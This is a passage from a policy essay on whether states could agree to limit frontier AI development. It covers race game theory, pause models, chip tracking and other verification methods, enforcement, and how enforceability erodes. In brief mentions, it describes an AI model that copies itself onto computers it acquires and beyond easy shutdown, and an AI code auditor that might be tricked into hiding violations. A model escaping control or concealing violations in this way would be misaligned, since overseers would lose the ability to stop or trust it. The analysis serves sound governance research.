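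*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this into a general rule. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, *W* the value of winning safely and *D* the harm if control is lost, both measured against a world in which nobody builds. Building while the rival holds back has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative, making restraint better, once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's claim that the risk would have to be well above 50 per cent is right only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

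The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. That affects what a government should do if its rival races, but not whether it should hold back when its rival holds back. The rule favours restraint by assuming that a world in which nobody builds is free of risk and will last. One commenter pointed out that *W* could be very large for an ageing leader who hoped that superintelligence would prevent their death.

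Other models with different assumptions also produce both games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assigns a payoff of *A* for finishing first and *B* for finishing second, and both countries lose *c* if either one rushes. A country that goes slowly against a rushing rival still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. Rushing against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is more than *c*, but if it is less, mutual caution is stable as well as mutual rushing.

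The RAND researchers also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that one of them finishes. While the finish is probably far off, each side has more to lose from a breakdown, because the other can respond to a betrayal by rushing in every later round. Cooperation can then survive even if the prize is large, as long as both countries are better off in the meantime when both are cautious than when both rush. Cooperation gets harder to sustain as the finish approaches, because fewer rounds are left to punish a betrayal.

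Both of these models treat the countries as equals, but Roussel and colleagues include a leader and a laggard. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win. Their formulas give two thresholds for the case where the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires. Both countries race if the multiple is below about 1.6. From there up to about 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced.

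Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win an even race 88 per cent of the time. Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, the leader does best to pause even if the laggard races, since it will probably win anyway. But the laggard keeps racing until the harm reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Between those two levels the leader pauses while the laggard races, so a cautious leader may have more trouble with a rival that is well behind than with an equal.

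Competition between companies can work in a similar way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that both face more danger as the more advanced one moves further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high levels pacing is the only equilibrium. Pacing becomes possible roughly when the danger from racing outweighs the extra profit growth from it. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

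*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argue that the race between states is better described as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds existential risk to a model of the race and finds that it could create conditions for cooperation. These papers don't settle which game the states are actually playing, because that depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe and want.

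A stag hunt fails if even one government is unworried about the risk. In Carlsmith's example, a government that thinks the risk is negligible values racing against a restrained rival at 1 and a shared order at 0.6, so it races. Its rival may still believe the 50 and 60 per cent figures, but it can predict this and has to race as well. The unworried government may not even want a treaty. With an even chance of winning, it values a mutual race at 0.6, the same as the shared order, and if it expects to win more often than not, it prefers the race. Someone would have to change that government's mind or offer it something else in return, because inspections would not help.

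The opposite can happen too. Suppose survival required both countries' projects to go well, and the two could fail independently. Joining a race would then reduce the chance of survival from 40 per cent to 20. A government should then hold back, even while its rival raced, if it valued a world in which the rival won more than a third as much as one in which it won itself. Racing may also provoke an attack. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that adversaries who see American AI as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action, and that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them.

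Carlsmith argues that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, where both governments do best if both slow down, a government that is certain its rival will defect will race, which gives the rival good reason to race as well. He does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down.

### Slowing down alone

A cautious country could also slow down without any agreement. Carlsmith describes two ways of doing this. A country that is "burning a lead" uses its head start for safety work and speeds up again before anyone overtakes it. This gains only as much time as the lead allows, and the country may have had to race to get the lead. A country that is "dropping out" slows down even though it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to be the one that causes the disaster. It can go on publishing safety research for others to use, but the countries still racing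 remain dangerous.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much time that might be. Gan's scenario begins when the leading country has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress.

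If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because less is left to copy as the gap narrows and the follower must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Suppose that research proceeds at a steady speed *a*, the initial gap is *G*, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. The follower then catches up after ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months. If copying is at first four times as fast as the follower's own research, the catch-up time is about twice the original lead. Gan therefore uses a catch-up time of 12 months, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project.

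In Gan's scenario, a leader that spends those 12 months on safety research reduces the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length reduces it only slightly more, to 27 per cent. But the leader has to end a unilateral pause at that point or the follower overtakes it, whereas a mutual pause can continue, lowering the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 per cent with the unilateral pause and 79 per cent with the 24-month mutual pause.

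A leader that slows down without stopping can also increase the danger. Gan examines a rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, that lets researchers use only models that are some months old. For the leader's own AI, the rule lowers the risk from 75 to 68 per cent. But when a follower is racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent. Most of the delay comes late, when AI is most capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

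Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader devotes 5 per cent of its compute to capability research and 25 per cent to safety, and uses the rest to serve customers, the global risk is 41 per cent. This is closer to what Dean and Larsen propose. A leader can also try to lengthen its lead. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, would add about three months to the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its chips, would add about a month and a half.

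### What would hold an agreement together

In modelling a mutual pause, Gan accepts the sceptics' main premise that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so without monitoring both race. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race openly. If one secretly breaks out and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the country that waits gets 0.6. Gan derives these payoffs from assumed development costs and values for survival and control of the future, and from a risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

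Both countries fund monitoring in advance. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country resumes development, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a probability *p* of timely discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*. That equals the 2.5 from keeping the agreement when *p* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors can deter cheating even when they are far from certain to catch it. But at that probability, a country that did cheat would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted real protection would have to fund more monitoring.

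Discovery is "in time" if it comes within the response window, which in the main version of the model is how long the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, but with compute doubling every six months, it shrinks to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors would then have to find a secret project sooner, which takes more intensive monitoring.

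Keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Under Gan's cost assumptions, that is enough to deter cheating as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9, after which adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement's advantage over a race.

The date moves a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

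| Change to the scenario | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of the control in an open race | 2.9 |
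| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so cheating is less tempting, and makes the agreement more valuable, so the countries will do more to protect it. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not actually break down in month 31.8. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, so by that month the leader is due to restart before a secret project could catch up, and the model no longer applies.

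Countries have less time to cooperate when their capabilities are closer to equal. If their capabilities are the same, whichever one breaks the agreement takes the lead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a short lead is not decisive. Cooperation between them is possible until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage takes a 12-month lead, but it is never possible if six months is enough.

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is in the same invented units. In a separate check, Gan varies inputs one at a time. Of those inputs, monitoring costs and compute growth change the date most, while changing the length of the 18-month dash to superhuman science hardly matters. The model also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspections might expose.

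The most problematic assumption is the level of danger. The payoffs use risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but Gan's own scenario makes a race much more dangerous, with a risk of 80 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for a full 36-month pause. With those figures, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than start racing. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to resume development does not deter it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

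The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. In every version Gan tests that has a window, the window is shorter after two years than at the start. Plan A's five-year pause would outlast all the dates in the table, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or some other change to the terms. If the agreement also limited the growth of compute, the window would shrink more slowly. Algorithmic progress would still be a problem, though. Carlsmith fears that even if governments controlled chips, each would expect the other to continue algorithmic research in secret and would do the same.

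In the model, a country cannot respond after its rival has built a controllable superintelligence, but it can respond while the rival is still catching up, which offers an answer to Ash's point about retaliation. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Gan's agreement does not need an outside penalty large enough to change them, because the punishment for cheating is that the race starts again.

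### The record of past agreements

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, thinks states will not keep to limits on AI for long. He argues in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) that past agreements show "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not." Governments signed climate agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, and then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise. Signatories have repeatedly violated the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Nuclear non-proliferation worked only where the United States and its allies kept up the pressure on particular states, and even there it slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

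Koonin expects limiting AI to be even harder than limiting emissions. A country that cuts its emissions gives up some income, but one that limits its AI may also give up military power, and the temptation to cheat will grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. He also thinks a treaty would restrain the countries that worry him least, because outsiders can see whether an open democracy is complying, while a secretive authoritarian state could cheat undetected.

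Supporters of a limit can accept most of the first point, since every model above assumes that states comply only when it suits them and is used to work out when that would be. The climate comparison is weaker, because a country that burns coal keeps the benefit and shares the harm with the whole world, whereas a country that loses control of a superintelligence is among its victims. Gan also notes that cooperation is easier when there are few players and the shared stake is large, and points to the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Koonin's account of self-interest includes the advantages of AI but not the harm from losing control of it. Leaving out that harm is reasonable only if governments will ignore it too, which some may do.

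A harder objection to answer is that restraint could lose democracies their lead over authoritarian states, which Carlsmith thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit. A perfect freeze would preserve that lead, but a real one might give authoritarian states time to catch up. If the two sides had to approve each other's next models, the leader might also have to reveal its methods.

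Democracies could also abandon an agreement. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term politics ahead of the long-term national interest. Koonin expects lasting restraint to be nearly impossible to defend at home because doctors, farmers and many others benefit from AI.

Carlsmith notes that efforts at restraint can mix rewards with pressure, as MIRI's draft does, so states need not join entirely voluntarily. But the more these efforts relied on cyberattacks or military strikes, the greater the risk of war between major powers.

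Koonin supports narrow agreements, such as bans on AI-assisted design of biological weapons and on AI-enabled attacks against nuclear command systems. These restrict uses of AI rather than its capabilities. He rejects a comprehensive treaty largely because he thinks nobody can detect AI development from outside, since a training run looks like any other computing job and "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". If inspectors could reliably detect the large training runs that frontier AI requires, compliance would no longer be optional for an authoritarian state, and Koonin's case against a treaty would be much weaker.

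## Whether a limit could be checked and enforced

Koonin bases his doubts about detection on a comparison with nuclear and biological weapons. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs reactors or enrichment plants, which satellites can photograph, and uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure. Nuclear tests shake the ground and leave traces in the air. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded inspectors for a time, but the inspectors knew what to look for. Biological weapons are harder to detect, since a good laboratory may be enough to make them. Even so, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinated its population before an attack might reveal its plans.

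The International Atomic Energy Agency can monitor nuclear programmes because they have facilities and materials to inspect. Koonin thinks AI has no equivalent, since the chips are on sale, researchers have published the basic methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

### How visible frontier training is

Frontier training requires industrial-scale facilities that outsiders can observe, although Koonin is right about small projects and finished models. A single H100 running at full speed would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Finishing in 100 days would take at least 11,600 of them, and in practice two or three times as many. In spring 2026 one of the largest known AI data centres, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and had cost $35 billion, according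 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and building permits.

Production and ownership of AI chips are concentrated too. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Someone renting compute through the cloud would probably be renting from a large company, and inspectors could require that company to keep records of its customers and their work.

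But outside observers have located only part of the world's AI computing power. The sites in Epoch AI's survey held about 5.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, or 26 per cent of the world total, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, so the survey probably misses few of the largest, but most chips are elsewhere. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so inspectors would need access to many buildings and to the records of many firms, not just the leading developers.

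In the technical study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on evading inspectors. They still think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if those countries had the political will to let inspectors in. However, most of the methods they survey need years of further research.

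Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 specialists and reached a similar view. They divide the task into four claims for inspectors to check:

1. Each data centre did the work that its owner declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The data centre did no other work on a large scale.
4. Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

Anyone trying to cheat has to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so excellent monitoring of known sites is worth little if a country can easily hide others.

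### Counting and finding the chips

Inspectors would start at the factories, where they could count new chips. They could then record each chip's changes of owner until it is scrapped. Scher and Thiergart expect that watching the factories and the few suppliers of their most specialised machines could prevent secret chip production for years.

Inspectors can visit to check that a chip is still where the records put it, or the chip can help to prove its location remotely. A server at a known position sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. A chip could delay its reply to seem further away, but it could not seem nearer. The chip signs each reply with a secret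 digital key, but someone who extracted the key could have another machine answer instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a determined government.

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for the chips it exports. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Congress may include it in this year's defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that it could comply. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate what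 country the chips are in. The company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between remote location checks, inspections and other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides only for "periodic" inspections. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to move anything incriminating.

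The most detailed assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It favours remote checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET thinks the United States could introduce this at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that it would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds significant shortcomings, which it thinks people have neglected. A system that catches only some smugglers is still useful for export controls, but a treaty would need a nearly complete count of chips, even from a government that controls the buildings where they are kept.

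Remote checks reveal only a chip's approximate position. A full list of data centres is more sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues don't see this as a decisive objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody has tracked them from the start. *Largest AI Data Center* puts the number sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments look for them using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity-use data, intelligence, and short-notice inspections, and then move them to monitored sites. Voluntary registration would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.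 The danger depends on how many chips are missing, not on their share of the total, so it would not help much that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones.

Even if tracing found 98.5 per cent of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project estimates it could, the missing 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 300,000. If one government had them all and could run them together at full speed, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four days. The missing chips would more likely belong to many owners in many countries, so the time a government needed would depend on how many of them it could bring together.

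Inspectors could also search for hidden data centres, but Scher and Thiergart think it is safer to rely on tracking the chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and a hidden site could look like any other industrial building. A search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but could miss smaller ones, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites.

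### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors at a declared site would count the chips, check the identity of a random sample, and use cameras to make sure that nobody removed or replaced any. This needs very little new technology, although the host country would have to accept foreign inspectors in some of its most valuable buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how long the main methods would take to prepare:

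| Method | Time needed | What the host would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Less than a year | Who has how much compute, and where |
| Counting chips on site | Less than a year | The size and layout of the site |
| Joint monitoring of gates and perimeter | Less than two years | What enters and leaves |
| Remote location checks | Two to four years | The approximate position of each chip |
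| Secure processor beside each chip | One to two years, then a year to make and fit | Possibly the contents of the chip's memory |

The secure processor is still a design. It would sit with the AI chip inside a sealed box that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor could confirm the chip's location, record its work or block forbidden work. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not built in a secret way to control the processor.

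### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. The basic method is to account for the chips' computing time. The owner declares what work the chips did, inspectors check the declaration, and the owner shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

A compute limit is easier to check when the ceiling is higher. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million hours of H100 time at full speed. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors could fail to account for a third of them and still know that no such run had taken place there that month. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a forbidden run takes only about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the site's chip-hours to rule one out.

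Inspectors could check a declaration by repeating random parts of the work on separate computers and comparing the results. They would need the code and usually the model's weights, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a special building where the inspecting side would supply and run the computers, while the host would guard the exits and let out only a small amount of information, ideally just whether the work had passed. Countries would still have to build these facilities, and researchers would need better tests for faked results.

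Scher and Thiergart also consider measuring a chip's power use and other outward signs. These measurements would reveal much less, but a government could probably disguise training as inference without slowing it unacceptably. The measurements would be more reliable if inspectors could briefly look at the code, record how the chips behaved during permitted work, and later check for changes.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights. A chatbot answering questions sends out little more than text. Engineers could therefore group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and slow ones to everything else. Each set could serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with cameras and visits,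 without seeing the code. The technology mostly exists, which makes this one of the best options if countries needed a limit soon. But it could rule out some legitimate work with images and video, and it might fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication.

In the long run, chips could keep signed records of their own work. Several companies already sell chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing what the other supplied. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to test Anthropic models. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile government, because lone researchers on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology.

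Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after making a chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would cost about $600 billion. It may therefore be better to attach separate devices that record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. High precision might require one device per chip, and so millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

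Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three rely on equipment: features inside the chips, devices that record data traffic, and sensors that measure power and similar signs. They expect all three to be open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these with little preparation, because a frontier project involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. It is uncertain how well these methods would work, since a government might use a small, loyal group, and AI is reducing the number of people it would need.

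Layers of verification that are too weak to deter cheating on their own can be enough together. If two independent layers each had a 20 per cent chance of discovering a violation in time, together they would have a 36 per cent chance, which is more than the 32 per cent that deters cheating in Gan's model. This holds only if the layers are independent, and they may not be, because a state that is good at silencing whistleblowers is probably also good at preparing staff for interviews.

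So far the world has spent very little on the technical layers. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for secure devices of this kind in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. Slow progress at that level of funding is weak evidence of what two worried governments could achieve.

### Checking for banned research

Koonin writes that a bedroom or a bunker can be an AI laboratory, and this is a serious problem for any treaty that restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Both figures are below the limits at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring, so much of the research it bans could continue without breaking its rules on chips.

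Turning a discovery into a more capable model is harder to hide than making the discovery. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could look at the code for every training run on a monitored cluster and ask where any unfamiliar method came from. A secret group might still make discoveries, but it could use them only on chips that inspectors had not found.

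Scher lists 28 ways of checking or discouraging banned research and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would be best at finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Governments could start offering these incentives and interviewing researchers almost at once.

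Automated checks inside known AI companies would take longer to develop. An AI system could review all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors, so the company would keep most of its secrets. Similar tools are already common for finding bugs. The reviewing system would have to resist attempts to trick it, and inspectors would need proof that it had reviewed all the code and was not helping to hide violations.

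A legal ban would have some effect even with weak checks, because most companies and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

These checks would intrude on people more than counting chips does. Inspectors might read unpublished ideas, monitor researchers' computers and question them about their work. Scher warns that a government could use such powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. Some of the methods are also unreliable. Scher includes lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to work well for screening.

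Scher thinks secret data centres are the most difficult problem, and automating AI research makes it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and experts, and the experts may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, the project needs only chips. Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, but verification would probably be much easier if the ban began before AI could do most of the research.

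### Penalties

An inspector's first evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties first ask for an explanation, then investigate, demand closer inspection, ask for a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips, and finally impose partial penalties. It may also be unclear whether a company acted alone or with its government's help. Baker and colleagues would therefore require governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that stayed silent would look complicit.

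If the violation is clear, other countries can protest, impose sanctions, stop selling chips, or withdraw security guarantees and shared access to AI. These measures would put the most pressure on a country that still needed foreign chips or protection. They might come too late to stop a country that already had enough hardware for a training run, because the run takes months and sanctions can take years to hurt.

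Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead the coalition that imposes the penalties, so it would be hard for anyone else to punish them. The main deterrent for each is probably the prospect that the other would resume development, as in Gan's model.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to build enforcement into the hardware. Under their "Compute Pause Button", chips could have a fixed limit on the number of operations they perform, or need a licence that a regulator renews. Clusters that exceeded the limit could also shut down automatically or on a remote command. They compare this to an employer deducting income tax before paying wages, whereas seizing illegal chips or fining a data centre afterwards is more like collecting unpaid tax.

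This would work faster than sanctions, but whoever controlled the licences could disable a rival's data centres for other reasons, perhaps during an unrelated crisis. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown. Alternatively, each country could issue its own licences from a few chips that inspectors monitor. The inspectors would know about every licence but could not refuse one, which would protect the country from sabotage but leave the inspectors able to monitor the limit, not enforce it. Both versions also need chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and current chips are probably not secure enough.

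### Force and the risk of war

The last resort is a cyberattack or a military strike on the data centre that breaks the limit. A large site is an easy target because it is hard to hide, but a threat to attack deters a government only if it believes the threat.

Suppose a government is 50 per cent sure that a rival's site is breaking the limit. It thinks a real violation, left alone, has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a strike has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Striking would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 16 percentage points (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8). If the government considers a major war just as bad, it should strike only if the chance of starting one is below 16 per cent. If it were 95 per cent sure of the violation, it could accept a risk of up to about 30 per cent. Good inspections therefore make the threat of a strike more believable and a war over a false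 alarm less likely.

The threat is more believable against a small country without nuclear weapons than against the United States or China. A strike on either of those two could well carry a risk of war above both of these figures, and each government would expect the other to know it. Force might help to keep other countries from overtaking a coalition of the two, but it is a poor way to make the two keep their own agreement. The AI Futures Project's plan tries to address this problem by making data centres deliberately vulnerable and having both sides accept in advance that they may lose them. That might make an attack on the chips seem less like the start of a wider war, but nobody can be confident that it would stay limited.

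Enforcement also depends heavily on how quickly a violator could succeed. MIRI's draft lets countries keep their chips so people can keep using existing AI, but MIRI acknowledges that this could make a breakout fast. If countries destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, so other governments could rely on negotiation and sanctions. If they had only a few months' warning, they might have to choose between using force and letting the breakout succeed, with little time to check the evidence.

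## How governments could lose the ability to impose a limit

Inspectors could find most frontier training today because a few factories make the chips, a few companies own most of them, and each training run needs thousands of them at once. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, a MIRI researcher who helped write its draft agreement, asks how long this will remain true, and whether governments that came to want a limit could still enforce it. The paper does not argue for imposing one now.

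Barnett describes fifteen developments that would make a limit harder or impossible to enforce, and rates how easily governments could reverse each:

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners learn to fool the monitoring |
| **Compute thresholds** | Algorithmic progress; new approaches that need far less training | Training across many small sites; research restrictions that fail | |
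| **Dangerous models** | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself | | |
| **Politics** | | Dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence |

Most of the political obstacles depend on choices that people can change, so governments can remove them. But governments can't make researchers forget an efficient training method, and they can't prove that a file no longer exists.

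Governments may cause some of the hardware problems themselves. A state that expects a ban might stockpile chips or keep inspectors out of its military data centres. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could still switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the use of existing AI. A war between the United States and China would be especially damaging because it would end negotiations and give both sides a reason to build stronger AI.

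### The model nobody can prove is gone

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. Until such a model exists, governments only need to control training, which takes tens of thousands of chips. Once it exists, they also have to control who runs it, and running it takes only a few chips. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on one of these clusters.

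Even a government that had destroyed every copy of a frontier model could not prove it to its rivals. Developers train such a model on many machines, each holding some or all of the weights, and save many intermediate versions. Someone could have copied any of these to a portable drive. Tamper-proof records of the training would not rule out a hidden copy, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Rivals would therefore want to monitor the developer's chips from then on, but even that would fail if someone had already taken a copy elsewhere.

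If the developer had shared a model's weights with a small group, police might stop the weights from spreading further, though they could never be sure they had succeeded. After a public release, thousands of people might have copies. A model that could acquire computers and copy itself onto them would be even harder to stop. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere. Even those measures might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

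This argument is strongest for a model that could do enormous harm from one small cluster, for instance by helping someone engineer a pathogen. It is weaker for a model that is dangerous because it speeds up AI research. Barnett thinks such a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, but a few chips can run only a few copies, and researchers normally need many more chips to test their ideas. If dangerous research requires a large cluster, inspectors may already be monitoring that cluster.

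### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today, and governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving a thousandfold margin. If algorithmic progress divides the required compute by *r* each year, the margin lasts ln(1,000)/ln(*r*) years.

The next danger is that clusters too small for inspectors to monitor will be enough. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and a home computer with a tenth of the speed of one H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹. Ignoring limits on memory, the capability comes within reach after this many years:

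| Yearly fall in compute required | A run below the 10²⁴ threshold | 16 H100s for a year | A home computer for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

Lowering the threshold addresses only the first column of dates, because governments would also have to find and monitor smaller clusters. They could also tolerate fewer missing chips. Today the run would occupy about 32,000 H100s for a year, but after three years of tenfold annual progress it would occupy 32.

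Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research. These could add a lot of time if they worked. If they slowed progress to a tenth of its pace, so that a tenfold improvement took ten years instead of one, the three years in the table would become thirty.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

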